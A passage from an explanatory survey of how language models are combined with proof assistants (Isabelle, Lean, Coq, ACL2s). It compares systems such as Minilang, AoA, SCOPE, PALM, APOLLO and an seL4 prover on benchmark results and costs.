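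Nobody had written proofs in Minilang, so Xu and colleagues built a program to translate existing ones from the Archive of Formal Proofs, Isabelle's public collection. It makes more than 20 passes, replacing words like `this` with explicit names and reducing different ways of writing a step to one. Isabelle accepted the translations of about 85% of the proofs. The program failed more often on proofs with many intermediate claims.

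Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on each language and tested them on 2,962 theorems from PISA. They also made a version of Isar that calls Sledgehammer as Minilang does, and a version of Minilang that never calls it. The results for one of the models, DeepSeek-Prover-Base v1.5, were:

| Language | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Minilang | 69.1 | 79.2 |
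| Isar with Sledgehammer | 63.9 | 74.3 |
| Isar | 40.2 | 50.5 |
| Minilang without Sledgehammer | 35.5 | 44.9 |

Minilang beat ordinary Isar by 29 percentage points, but about 24 points came from Sledgehammer and only 5 from the language. Fewer syntax errors explain just one of those 5 points. The rest came about because steps failed less often and Sledgehammer could prove more of the goals, which suggests that the models also planned slightly better in the simpler language.

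Without Sledgehammer, Minilang did worse than Isar. Each Minilang tactic acts on one goal at a time, so a model writing a whole proof must keep track of how many goals remain without seeing them. In 37.4% of the failures, the model stopped too early. In Isar, it could try a general tactic such as `auto` on all the goals at once. A simpler language therefore seems to need strong automation.

### A proof as a tree

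Xu and colleagues left repair out of these tests to isolate the effect of the language. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system from the same group, AoA (Agent over AST), in which a general-purpose model builds Minilang proofs and repairs them in a loop, without fine-tuning. An abstract syntax tree (AST) contains the parts of a program or proof without the spelling details of its source text. The model writes each part of the tree in JSON, a data format that general-purpose models already use to call tools.

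Most proof agents work like coding agents. The model edits a text file, runs the proof assistant and gets back an error with a line number. It then has to read the code around that line and often request the proof state there separately. Every request sends the whole conversation to the model again, which is expensive. If the model inserts three lines near the top of the file, everything below moves down by three, so any line numbers it has already looked up for that code are wrong.

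AoA stores the proof as a tree of alternating goals and operations. A goal contains the operations that prove it, and an operation contains any new goals it creates. An empty slot marks an unfinished part of the proof. Each node's address gives its path from the root, so 2.1.4 is the fourth operation in the first subgoal of the second operation. The tree also stores the results of running each operation, so the model can read the proof state beside the step that produced it.

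Xu and colleagues give the example of a binary search tree, which stores numbers so that everything to the left of a number is smaller and everything to the right is larger. The theorem is that inserting x into a tree t adds x and changes nothing else:

elems(insert(x, t)) = {x} ∪ elems(t)

The proof starts as this goal with one empty slot, at address 1. The model fills the slot with an induction on t:

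```json
{"operation": "Induction", "target": "t", "proofs": "Given_Later"}
```

Isabelle runs the induction, and AoA returns the changed part of the tree. In outline, the whole tree is now:

```
goal: elems(insert(x, t)) = {x} ∪ elems(t)
  1  Induction on t
     1.1  t is an empty tree (a leaf)
          1.1.1  empty slot
     1.2  t has left subtree l, value v, right subtree r
          known: the theorem holds for l and for r
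          1.2.1  empty slot
```

The leaf case is easy, so the model can fill 1.1.1 with the operation `Obvious`, which leaves the goal to automated provers. In 1.2.1 it splits the proof into the cases x < v, x = v and x > v. When x < v, insertion only affects the left subtree, so the model states one lemma:

insert(x, ⟨l, v, r⟩) = ⟨insert(x, l), v, r⟩

The elements of the tree on the right are those of insert(x, l), together with v and the elements of r. By the induction hypothesis, insert(x, l) contains x and the elements of l, which completes the case. The case x > v works the same way, with r in place of l, and if x = v, then x is already in the tree. The model writes only the lemma, and the automated provers do these calculations.

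Four kinds of edit are available:

- *Fill* puts operations in an empty slot.
- *Insert* adds operations before an existing node. The new node gets an address between its neighbours', so the existing ones keep theirs.
- *Amend* replaces a node. Normally this discards everything below it, but if one operation replaces another and creates the same number of goals, the proofs of those goals stay in place.
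- *Delete* removes a node and everything below it.

Suppose the model had written the lemma for x < v with the new element on the right. The automated provers would fail on it, and AoA would report the failure at that node. The model could then amend the lemma without touching the leaf case or the other two branches. Isabelle would need to recheck only the amended node and any later steps in the same block, because an operation in Minilang cannot affect anything outside its block. AoA's design therefore favours local repair, although the model could still delete the induction and start again.

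### How well AoA works

Xu and colleagues compared AoA with an Isabelle agent from Amazon's Automated Reasoning Group, which edits Isar as text and can also call Sledgehammer. They tested both agents on competition problems from miniF2F and verification conditions from the Pearl part of NTP4VC, a benchmark drawn from real verification projects. Each agent had up to three hours per problem.

AoA proved 92% of 50 verification conditions and Amazon's agent proved 38%, both using OpenAI's GPT 5.5. With the same model, AoA proved 89.2% of the full Pearl set. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* introduced the benchmark in January 2026, and the best specialised prover it tested had a first-attempt success rate of 2.08% on 600 conditions. A single attempt is a much harsher test than three hours of repair, so only part of the difference is progress. With GPT 6 sol, AoA solved every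 problem in miniF2F at an average cost of $0.17.

Cost matters more for a project like seL4. Xu and colleagues count about 70,000 proof goals in it, or 140,000 including those that appeared and disappeared as the project changed. At $12.60 per goal, the average cost that the developers of a simple Lean agent reported across several benchmarks, the model fees would be between $0.9 million and $1.8 million. AoA cost an average of $3.90 for each Pearl condition it proved with GPT 5.5. At that rate, the 70,000 goals would cost about $270,000 if they were as hard as the Pearl conditions, though many are probably easier.

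On the verification conditions that both agents proved with GPT 5.5, Amazon's agent made 194 tool calls per problem and AoA made 50. Source text and proof states made up 63% of the model's input in Amazon's agent and 34% in AoA. Amazon's agent would have cost 2.9 times as much as AoA even if it had reused earlier input at the same discounted rate.

### How much comes from the language and how much from the tree

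AoA differs from Amazon's agent in both the proof language and how the model edits proofs. To separate the effects of these two differences, Xu and colleagues built a third agent that edits Minilang as ordinary text, with the grammar and some examples in its prompt. All three agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

| Agent | What the model edits | Verification conditions (31) | miniF2F (73) |
|---|---|---|---|
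| Amazon's agent | Isar text | 48.4% | 89.0% |
| Text-editing agent | Minilang text | 80.6% | 98.6% |
| AoA | Minilang tree | 93.5% | 100% |

On the verification conditions, these percentages correspond to 15, 25 and 29 problems. The sample is small because Xu and colleagues stopped the test after 31 problems, when Amazon's agent had already cost over $1,500.

The language may not account for all ten extra problems, or the tree for all four, because the agents also differ in other ways. Amazon's agent has its own prompts and a memory feature, and it has to decide when to call Sledgehammer, while Minilang calls automated provers routinely. On PISA, this routine use of Sledgehammer mattered far more than the rest of the language, and the same may be true here. Xu and colleagues accept that the comparison is not fully controlled. They thought a fully controlled one was impractical because encoding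 all of Isar as a tree would make the interface unwieldy.

The comparison between the two Minilang agents is fairer, but a difference of four problems could be partly luck. The number of edits and tokens they used is better evidence. On the verification conditions, the text-editing agent made an average of 40.7 edits per problem and AoA made 28.3. On the problems that both solved, the text-editing agent used 3.9 times as many tokens. On miniF2F, the two agents made almost the same number of edits, 5.7 and 5.6, and AoA wrote slightly more output because JSON is longer than the proof text it replaces. The tree seems to help mainly with hard proofs that need many repairs.

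The benchmark may also favor the system. Xu is lead author on the Minilang, AoA and NTP4VC papers, and all the Pearl problems come from one verification tool, Why3. AoA might do less well on verification conditions that another tool generates in a different style.

### Does a new language need new training data?

A new language is normally at a serious disadvantage because models have seen few examples of it. Newer models such as Opus 4.8, however, may have trained on the Minilang corpus of about 340,000 proofs that Xu and colleagues published on December 22, 2025. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the miniF2F test with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released four weeks before the corpus. It solved 72 of the 73 problems with a 3-hour limit and all of them with a 4.5-hour limit.

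Opus 4.5 could not have learned Minilang from those proofs, but it used the language well once it had a description of the operations and could see what each one did. It also worked without any corrections of failed Minilang proofs. For a strong general-purpose model, a good interface can apparently replace much of the training that smaller provers need.

This evidence has limits. Opus 4.5 may have seen some examples of Minilang, since the first paper on it was public from July 2025. It may also have seen miniF2F problems, because the benchmark is old and widely used. Xu and colleagues did not repeat the test on verification conditions. They also note that Minilang stays close to ordinary mathematical reasoning, and that a language further from such reasoning might be harder to use without training.

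### SCOPE and the cost of writing every number

A much more restrictive design prevents the model from writing proof text. In *SCOPE* (2026), Zhou and Li use a model with only 135 million parameters, less than a fiftieth the size of a 7-billion-parameter prover. At each step, the model chooses an operator and its arguments from fixed lists, and a symbolic engine carries out the operation in exact arithmetic. When the model has finished, another program turns the chain of operators into a Lean proof.

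One of their problems is to prove this inequality:

v² + 2u² + 2w² + z² − 2yv + y² + 2x² + 4v − 12u − 4w − 4z − 4y − 8x + 57 ≥ −7

The usual method is to move everything to the left and write it as a sum of squares. At each step, the model chooses a square to remove and the engine computes what is left. After five steps, the inequality has become:

(−v + y − 2)² + 2(w − 1)² + 2(u − 3)² + (z − 2)² + 2(x − 2)² + 28 ≥ 0

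The inequality holds because squares are never negative and 28 is positive. The model's sixth and last decision is to classify the remainder as zero, as one of the six perfect squares from 4 to 49, or as anything else. For 28, it should choose "anything else".

Zhou and Li argue that writing such proofs directly is hard because every number has to be right. Suppose a proof contains k integers, and a model writes the i-th correctly with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The probability that all are correct is the product of these probabilities. If none of them exceeds p, then

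P(proof is correct) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ ≤ pᵏ

When Zhou and Li trained their model to write whole proofs, it got about 79% of the integers right on 20 test problems whose proofs averaged 14.9 integers. The bound on the chance of a fully correct proof is then 0.79^14.9, or about 3%, and the model proved one of the 20. With 95% accuracy per integer the bound would be 47%, and with 99% it would be 86%. A model can therefore score well token by token and still produce hardly any valid proofs.

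To test the bound, Zhou and Li simulated random changes to integers in 2,617 correct proofs. The formula predicted that 53.0% would remain correct, and 55.8% did. The difference came from numbers that don't affect whether the proof works, such as the positive multiplier of a square. This is good evidence that nearly every integer matters, but it doesn't show that a model's errors are independent, because the simulation made the changes independent by design. If a model's errors cluster in certain proofs, more proofs will be correct than the formula predicts.

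The bound also applies to a single attempt without repair. At 79% accuracy, a proof with 15 integers has about three wrong ones on average. A repairer that could find and correct those three would not have to get the other 12 right again, but Lean's arithmetic errors rarely show which number is wrong.

On the main test of 218 problems, the model that wrote its own proofs chose the right chain of operators for 117 but proved none of them. A version that only chose the operators, with a program writing the proof, solved 117. This is unusually direct evidence that models can plan proofs they cannot write.

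All 101 remaining failures occurred at the last step. The model needed the remainder's current value to classify it, but SCOPE showed the value from one step earlier. When Zhou and Li corrected this, the score rose from 117 to 191. They also tried giving the last step more weight in training, which lowered the score both before the correction (110 instead of 117) and after it (172 instead of 191). Extra weight in training could not make up for the missing information. The delay was a flaw in SCOPE's own design, so the gain of 74 problems measures the harm from hiding the current state, not SCOPE's improvement over systems that already display it.

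DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a prover with 7 billion parameters, solved 18 of the 218 problems, and its successor, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved none. But these models date from 2024 and 2025, and they had to write whole proofs in one attempt, without the engine or any feedback. Zhou and Li say readers should not treat the comparison as a ranking of reasoning ability. They also used the same programs to generate the test problems as the training problems, and the test covers just three families: induction identities, polynomial inequalities and divisibility.

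SCOPE covers a much smaller share of problems that its designers did not generate. Of the 132,378 usable problems in Lean-Workbook, a public collection, 84,267 matched none of SCOPE's problem families. Zhou and Li could produce proofs to test for only 3,536 of the rest, and Lean accepted 2,132 of these, or 1.6% of the usable problems. This figure overstates the model's contribution because other programs chose some of the operators. The model solved 281 of 1,525 problems from newer families in a separate test where it made every choice itself.

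### Certificates and lemma libraries

Some fields already have a natural, simple symbolic language. Engineers often prove that a system is safe by finding a barrier certificate, a function that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. A candidate certificate is one short formula, from which a program can derive the statements that need proof. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes the formula, and each resulting statement is sent to automated provers or to Lean.

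In one of their examples, a system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed a rule for controlling the system and the function 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside the unit circle and negative outside it. Automated provers confirmed that the controls stay within their limits, that the function is not negative at any starting point, and that it is negative throughout the unsafe disc. The remaining step was to prove that the function increases along the system's path wherever that path touches the circle, so that the system can't leave. This statement contains a cosine, and the one suitable automated prover ran out of time. The model then wrote a Lean proof, which succeeded on the third attempt after failures caused by a missing lemma name and a mismatched argument.

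LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 systems, 63 of which it would have verified from the first proposal without feedback. Cao and colleagues also took 26 statements whose first Lean proof had failed and varied the information they gave the model. It repaired one proof when told only that the proof had failed, 17 when given Lean's raw output, and 21 when given a classified error with its location, the remaining goal and, for unknown names, similar lemmas from Mathlib. So presenting the feedback more simply can help even when the model still writes ordinary Lean.

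Another approach is to give the model a richer vocabulary. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds small libraries of reusable lemmas, so that a model can cite in one line what it would otherwise have to prove again. The system alternates between attempting training problems and condensing the intermediate results into general lemmas, and it drops lemmas it seldom uses. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it solved 104 of 154 inequality problems, compared with 55 without a library.

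Earlier evidence on such libraries was discouraging. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined LEGO-Prover's logs and found that the system had reused exactly one learned lemma, once. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) found no evidence of reuse. DreamProver does reuse its lemmas, which appear in 71 of the 104 inequality proofs, but the benefit depends on the quality of the library. When Zhang and colleagues removed the repeated refinement and the step that groups similar results, the system solved 53 problems, slightly fewer than with no library at all.

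### Building and covering

The main objection to all these systems is that someone has to build each abstraction, which then covers only part of the field. SCOPE needs a new operator, with its own exact computation and Lean template, for each new kind of step. Extending it can also reduce its performance on problems it already handled. When Zhou and Li added training data for more of the public problems, the score on their original test fell from 191 to between 172 and 184. DreamProver needs a separate library for each area of mathematics, and LLM2Cert works only where a certificate of a known form would prove the result.

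This objection applies less to Minilang, which simplifies the steps of a proof but keeps Isabelle's full language for statements, so users can still state the same theorems. Its `APPLY` command runs any Isabelle tactic when the simpler commands are not enough. Xu and colleagues believe that Minilang's core could be ported to Lean, since most of its commands have counterparts there. But they wrote in 2025 that Lean's general-purpose automation was not yet ready or stable, and Minilang did worse in their tests without Sledgehammer, which provides such automation in Isabelle.

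A broad abstraction like Minilang therefore depends heavily on the automated provers behind it. When they fail to close a goal, the claim may be false, its proof may need induction, or the provers may need another hint or more time. The model has to identify the cause before it can choose a repair.

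## The case for joining the planner and the prover more closely

Besides checking whether a proof is correct, a proof assistant can show the proof state after every step. Related tools can prove small goals, search for lemmas and find counterexamples to false claims. A model that writes a whole proof and then gets back an error message uses little of this. If the second line of its proof claims something false, everything it builds on that line is useless. A counterexample tool might have revealed the mistake before the model wrote the third line.

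Some researchers therefore want planning, search and checking to exchange information throughout the proof. AoA's tree already does some of this by showing the proof state beside each step, but the exchange doesn't require a new language. Designs differ mainly in how often they do this. The loosest use a program to repair a finished draft, others check a plan one gap at a time, and the tightest run every tactic as soon as the model proposes it.

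### Repairing a finished draft by program

In *Proof Automation with Large Language Models*, Lu, Delaware and Zhang (2024) first asked GPT-3.5 to prove 579 Coq theorems from Verdi, a project that verifies distributed systems, and classified 520 errors. In about half of them, the model had applied a theorem whose conclusion didn't match the goal. In another 15%, it had referred to a theorem or hypothesis that didn't exist. The drafts often had a sensible structure, with induction in the right place, but failed in individual steps.

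Many of these errors looked simple enough for a program to fix, so Lu and colleagues built one, called PALM. The model writes a single draft and never sees an error message. PALM runs the draft one tactic at a time and has four repairs available when a tactic fails:

- If a name doesn't exist, PALM tries similar names until one works.
- If a new hypothesis has a name that is already in use, PALM adds an apostrophe to it.
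- If the draft marks a subgoal with the wrong bullet symbol, PALM substitutes the one Coq expects.
- If a theorem exists but doesn't fit the way the model used it, PALM passes it to a tactic that looks for another way to apply it.

When these fail, PALM calls CoqHammer, which sends the current goal to automated provers much as Sledgehammer does in Isabelle. If CoqHammer can't prove the goal, PALM undoes the last tactic and tries CoqHammer again on the earlier goal. When it has undone a whole branch of an induction without success, it discards the induction, including the other branches.

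One test theorem was that a ≤ a × a for every integer a. GPT-3.5 correctly split the proof into the cases where a is zero, positive or negative, but then started an unnecessary induction in the positive case. CoqHammer could not prove the first branch of that induction. PALM removed the induction, and CoqHammer then proved the positive case.

On 10,842 theorems from CoqGym, GPT-3.5 proved 3.7% alone and 40.4% with PALM. Without backtracking, PALM proved only 6.5%, whereas removing any one of the four repairs lowered the score by 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points. Most of the gain therefore depends on CoqHammer. Llama-3-8B, a small model that proved 0.1% of the theorems alone, reached 31.7% with PALM. Backtracking can undo a draft almost to its first line, leaving CoqHammer to prove nearly the whole theorem, so some of these proofs probably depend little on the model's plan. The comparison doesn't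 include CoqHammer alone, which would have shown how many. *IsabeLLM* (2026) similarly tries Sledgehammer on a failed proof in Isabelle before asking the model again.

PALM discards the part of the draft it can't repair. *APOLLO* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) keeps the sound parts of a failed Lean proof and returns the rest to the model. The program first corrects simple syntax errors, such as keywords from an older version of Lean. It then divides the proof into nested blocks and deletes bad lines or blocks, or inserts the placeholder `sorry`, until Lean accepts what is left. Lean's automatic tactics, such as `nlinarith` and `simp`, try to fill each gap. Each remaining gap becomes a separate lemma with its own hypotheses, and the model gets up to 32 attempts to prove it. The program treats a failed proof of a lemma in the same way, so the gaps get smaller each time. Finally, it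 reassembles the proof and checks that no `sorry` remains.

The table shows results on the 244 test problems of miniF2F. APOLLO's sample counts are averages, and many of its samples are short proofs of lemmas.

| Model | Fresh attempts | With APOLLO |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 24.6% (32 samples) | 40.2% (8 samples) |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 64.7% (25,600 samples) | 65.6% (362 samples) |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview, 7B | 70.8% (1,024 samples) | 75.0% (307 samples) |
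| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 84.0% (64 samples) | 84.9% (63 samples) |

For Goedel-Prover-SFT, APOLLO also cut token use from 12.7 million per problem to 179,000. Goedel-Prover-V2, the strongest model, benefited much less. It gained 0.9 points, or about two problems, and reached the same score without APOLLO when it had 128 samples. General-purpose models gained the most, partly because they made many syntax errors. Ospanov and colleagues report that o3-mini improved by 36.9 points, but the baseline was a single attempt without APOLLO.

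### Planning before proving

In both of these systems, the plan is whatever structure the first draft has. An earlier system, Draft, Sketch, and Prove, produces the plan first. A model turns an informal proof into a formal proof sketch, and automated provers fill the gaps. Lu and colleagues' own version of it proved 22.9% of the CoqGym theorems, a little over half of PALM's score. It couldn't repair errors, so any mistake in the sketch made the proof fail. It was also at a disadvantage because GPT-3.5 had to write the informal proofs, which people can otherwise supply.

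DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in 2025, also breaks a hard problem into smaller steps that can be solved independently. The MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes this as the model's core idea. But learning to split a problem evidently doesn't teach a model what to do when one of the parts fails, since the 7B version often produced incoherent text when Gupta and colleagues gave it Lean's error messages.

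*Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (Hou, 2026) presents Isabellm, an Isabelle system that runs on a laptop and has a separate planner and prover. The planner writes an outline in Isar and passes each gap to the prover, which builds a proof one tactic at a time. The prover keeps a fixed number of partial proofs and prefers those with the fewest goals left. It asks a language model for three to eight tactics for each partial proof and runs them in Isabelle. If the number of goals stops falling, the prover increases the randomness of the model's suggestions and eventually adds standard moves such as induction on a variable in the goal.

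Isabellm can prove some lemmas that Sledgehammer can't. Hou had language models write all the code, but even GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro struggled to implement the part that fills gaps in an outline and repairs it when a gap stays open. Current models are considerably better programmers, but the earlier models' difficulty suggests that coordinating a plan with many partial proofs is harder than running one tactic and reading the result, because the system must decide what to keep, what to retry and when to change the plan.

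### Searching one step at a time

The most detailed example of tight coupling is a system for seL4, a verified microkernel. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that whole-proof generation is poorly suited to such projects. Most seL4 proofs are lists of tactics, and a tactic's effect is clear only from the proof state. The project also has its own tactics, such as `wp`, which works backwards through a program to find what must be true before it runs.

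One example is a theorem that swapping the contents of two capability slots, which hold access rights in seL4, leaves no dangling pointers. The human proof has three short steps, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both failed to prove the theorem. They misused `wp` or cited lemmas that didn't exist, and several rounds of feedback from Isabelle didn't help.

He and colleagues instead fine-tuned small models to predict one step from the current proof state. They replayed about 26,000 existing seL4 proofs in Isabelle and recorded the state before every step, which gave them 181,887 training pairs.

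The resulting system builds a tree of proof states. In each round, it selects up to five promising states, and the model proposes 128 steps for each. Isabelle runs every step. The system ranks the new states by how confident the model was in the steps that led to them. If the model gave those L steps probabilities p₁ to p_L, the default score is

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L

Dividing by L keeps long proofs from ranking low just because they are long. A path of five steps, each with probability 0.5, gets the same score as a single step with probability 0.5.

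When Isabelle rejects a step, a program tries to repair it. If the tactic was wrong, the program keeps the lemmas the step cited and combines them with 12 common tactics. If a cited lemma doesn't exist, the program selects 128 facts relevant to the goal and substitutes those whose names are closest to the invented name.

The system also removes states that aren't worth exploring. QuickCheck tests a goal on random values, Nitpick searches for small counterexamples, and a third tool detects states equivalent to earlier ones. For one theorem about overflow in signed arithmetic, the model proposed 8,445 steps, of which 44.2% led to duplicate states. Of the rest, 52.3% led to states with a counterexample, leaving about a quarter of the original steps. If the search fails, the system sends the 16 best states to Sledgehammer.

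Using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the system proved 77.6% of the seL4 theorems in the evaluation, although the paper's counts of 2,167 proved and 692 unsolved theorems give 75.8%. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%, and an earlier model fine-tuned to write whole proofs, 7.8%.

He and colleagues also tested simpler versions on a random sample of 200 theorems:

| Version | Theorems proved (%) |
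|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek with tree search | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek with tree search and retrieval of similar steps and lemmas | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek with tree search, retrieval and Sledgehammer | 52.0 |
| Fine-tuned model with tree search and Sledgehammer | 70.0 |

The first four rows isolate the effect of coupling because they use the same model. Search added 7 points, retrieval about 20 and Sledgehammer 19. The last row changes the model and also drops retrieval, so its 18 extra points may understate the value of fine-tuning. In a more direct test, with tree search but no Sledgehammer, the original Mistral model proved nothing and the fine-tuned one proved 59.8%. Coupling alone can't make up for a small model's lack of knowledge of the project's tactics. The case for closer coupling therefore overlaps with the case for more training, although the useful data here were correct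 steps rather than corrected failures.

The evidence for repairing and filtering steps is weaker, although He and colleagues call every component essential. They looked at 220 theorems for which fewer than 5% of the model's proposed steps were valid. Repair made it possible to prove 11.8% of them, which is about 26 theorems, or roughly 1% of the full evaluation. Filtering saved effort but did not directly increase the success rate.

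Step-by-step search also often fails on long proofs, and more frequent feedback doesn't fix this. The success rate falls to about 20% on theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines. In the test sets where He and colleagues recorded search depth, 96% of the failed searches had gone more than ten steps deep before running out of budget. Sledgehammer closed none of the goals left over from the 241 failures in the validation set. He and colleagues suggest having a large general-purpose model plan the proof and small models generate the steps.

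### Turning search results into training data

The proof assistant accepts or rejects every step that the search tries, which gives each step a label. Isabellm logs these results and trains a small model to predict whether a tactic will work, based on features such as the kind of tactic, the number of open goals and how well the cited lemmas match the goal. Its search then tries the tactics most likely to work first. The model can learn from failures without anyone having to find the correct proof. But the proof assistant may accept a tactic that doesn't help finish the proof, so the label is a poor guide to whether a plan is good.

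Learning to plan is harder because public proofs rarely come with the idea behind them. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (Simon, Eble and Radons, 2026) proposes reconstructing that idea from the finished proof. Explaining a known proof is usually easier than finding one, so a model may be able to extract a useful plan for a theorem it can't yet prove.

The method trains one model to do three things. Given a theorem and its proof, it writes a detailed plan and condenses it into a short idea. Given only the theorem, it predicts the short idea and expands it into a detailed plan. Given the theorem and a plan, it searches for a proof, one tactic at a time. For the formula 1 + 2 + … + m = m(m + 1)/2, the short idea might be "induction on m", and the detailed plan would describe how to use the formula for m to prove the one for m + 1.

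Lean can't check a plan in plain English, so Simon and colleagues measure how much it helps. They hide the known proof, give the model the plan and run the search several times. If a fraction r of the runs succeed and their proofs have an average length of ℓ tactics, the plan's usefulness is

r + η/ℓ

where η sets how strongly to favour short proofs. A plan with no successful runs scores zero. From several plans for the same theorem, the method keeps the best one, minus a penalty if the short idea isn't much shorter than the detailed plan, and discards them all if none scores high enough. The model then trains on the selected plan and a proof found with it.

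This connects the planner and the prover most closely, since the prover's results determine what the planner learns. Simon and colleagues have written the software for this but haven't tested it. The selection step discards every theorem that the model can't prove even with a plan, so the hardest theorems may again contribute no data.

### What feedback helps with termination proofs

Most of these systems change several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much the exchange of information matters. Medley and Manolios (2026) varied that exchange directly in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*. They worked with ACL2s, a proof assistant that, like Lean and Rocq, requires a proof that each recursive function eventually stops.

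Such a proof usually needs a measure, a natural number that gets smaller with every recursive call. Suppose f(x, y) stops when x is negative and otherwise calls f(x + y, y − 1). It isn't obvious that this ends, because x can grow for a long time. But with the measure m(x, y) = (y + 1)² + 2x,

m(x, y) − m(x + y, y − 1) = 1

Each recursive call therefore lowers the measure by 1. The function makes a call only when x is at least zero, so the measure can't be negative at that point, and the calls can't go on forever. A language model has to find the measure, and ACL2s tries to prove that it decreases.

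Medley and Manolios tested two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, with increasing amounts of feedback. At the first level, the model received no feedback and tried again. The second level added its last measure, and the third added any errors that stopped ACL2s from accepting the measure as a definition. The fourth added the result of the failed proof, which was a counterexample if ACL2s could find one and otherwise a diagnostic message. Because the levels were cumulative, comparing adjacent levels shows the effect of the added information. They also ran versions that included the history of all earlier attempts.

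Both models did best with the most detailed feedback on the latest attempt and no history. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues' finding that a model repairs Lean proofs better when it sees only its latest attempt. Giving the models the full output that a human user would see worked less well than giving them the more limited versions. For gpt-oss-120b, trying again with no feedback was among the four best options. Medley and Manolios point out that repeated sampling also worked well for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. In one configuration, it solved 55% of miniF2F with one attempt and 73% with 1,024, without seeing any error messages.

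They then moved the planning to ACL2s, whose built-in termination analysis splits a function into its separate loops and tries to prove that each one ends. When the analysis failed on a loop, the program prompted the model for a measure for that loop alone and passed the answer back as a hint. This solved 39% more problems than the best model alone and more than three times as many as the built-in analysis alone.

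The combined system also did better than running the model and the built-in analysis side by side and taking whichever succeeded first. This comparison matters because any two different tools will solve more problems together than either does alone. The built-in analysis solved only nine problems that the model missed, so most of the improvement came from exchanging subproblems and measures.

However, the test problems favoured this design. Medley and Manolios made each one by joining two existing functions with a switch that selects between them. The built-in analysis splits such a function back into its two original parts, but it may not split real programs as cleanly.

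The models were surprisingly bad at making the same split. If a model succeeds 80% of the time at proving that each of two functions stops, it should succeed on the combination about 64% of the time, since adding the two measures gives a valid measure for the whole. On seven of ten hard problems, gpt-oss-120b did no better than such an estimate, and often did worse. Explaining in the prompt how the functions were joined made little difference. Both models are well behind the current best, so stronger models may not share this weakness.

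### A Lean system with the model held fixed

Tan's thesis tests a more ambitious system, in which the model plans as well as proves. The system first tries to prove a Lean theorem directly. If that fails, it writes a sketch with named intermediate claims and turns each claim into a separate theorem. If the proof of a claim fails, the system can repair it or split the claim again. After the system combines the parts, Lean rechecks the whole proof. In the fullest version, a proof reviser uses Lean's feedback to choose whether to continue a repair, change the sketch or give up on a branch.

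For example, one task was to write a function that joins two arrays and prove that it is correct. Simple repair failed, but the full system divided the proof into three claims: the result has the right size, its first part matches the first array, and its second part matches the second. It proved each claim and combined them.

Tan used GPT-5.3 Codex throughout, so the differences between versions don't come from the underlying model. The pilot set contains 26 verified-programming tasks that an initial run had failed to solve.

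| Version | Solved (of 26) | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Direct proof with up to five repairs | 12 | 159 |
| Direct proof with repairs and Lean tools | 6 | 56 |
| Shallow splitting | 7 | 4,204 |
| Shallow splitting with repair | 14 | 4,945 |
| Recursive splitting | 11 | 5,962 |
| Recursive splitting with a larger budget | 15 | 8,775 |
| Recursive splitting with repair and tools for each claim | 17 | 3,194 |
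| Full system with proof reviser | 18 | 3,231 |

The main result is that the full system solved 18 tasks (69.2%), compared with 12 (46.2%) for direct repair. But the full system made about 20 times as many model calls, and nobody tested direct repair with the same budget. The comparison therefore rules out a better model as the explanation for the gain, but the extra attempts could still explain it. Based on the reported costs, the six additional tasks cost about $19 each, compared with $1.57 for each task that direct repair solved.

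Comparisons between the splitting versions are more informative because their budgets are more similar. Adding repair to shallow splitting raised the number of solved tasks from 7 to 14 with only 18% more calls. Recursive splitting without effective repair solved fewer tasks than shallow splitting with repair and used more calls. The evidence for the proof reviser is weak because it added only one solved task and the version that used it also lacked the Lean tools.

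Merely giving the model tools to search for lemmas and inspect proof states didn't help either. On the pilot set, the score fell from 12 to 6, and on 187 tasks from VERINA, a benchmark of verified programs in Lean, it fell from 117 to 109. Tan concludes that tools need a program that controls when they are used. But the versions with tools made fewer than half as many model calls, which may explain part of the drop.

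The full system with tools solved seven of the 42 VERINA tasks that the simpler versions had left unsolved, at a reported cost of about $43 each. Here too, more attempts with direct repair might have solved some of them.

Tan also built Dalek-Bench, a much harder test based on a verified version of curve25519-dalek, a cryptography library in Rust. Each of its 190 tasks centres on the correctness of one function, and most also require proofs of helper lemmas (up to 179). On a sample of 30 tasks, direct repair solved three without tools and five with them. The recursive system had solved two, but its run was incomplete when Tan reported the results. It often used its budget on splitting claims without producing any that were close enough to a proof to repair.

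### The cost of building these systems

A tightly coupled system requires a lot of engineering, much of it specific to one proof assistant. He et al. had to build a new interface to Isabelle that can save, copy and restore proof states. The interface also needed a cache, because a single proof step in one part of seL4 can take more than a minute. PALM's repairs depend on the wording of Coq's error messages and on CoqHammer's tactics, and Lu et al. implemented PALM for three versions of Coq.

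The benefit may also shrink as models improve. APOLLO helped the best prover in its tests much less than the weakest model, and He and colleagues ask whether a strong model that calls the tools directly could replace parts of their system. A fixed repair rule is most useful when it corrects a mistake the model makes often, such as writing in an outdated version of Lean, and it becomes useless once newer models stop making that mistake.

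But joining the planner and the prover doesn't always take much work. The ACL2s system needed only a short feedback cycle, because its built-in analysis could already report which loop it was stuck on and accept a measure as a hint. It seems sensible to start where the proof assistant already has an interface for exchanging the relevant information with a human user.

### Plans that no prover can complete

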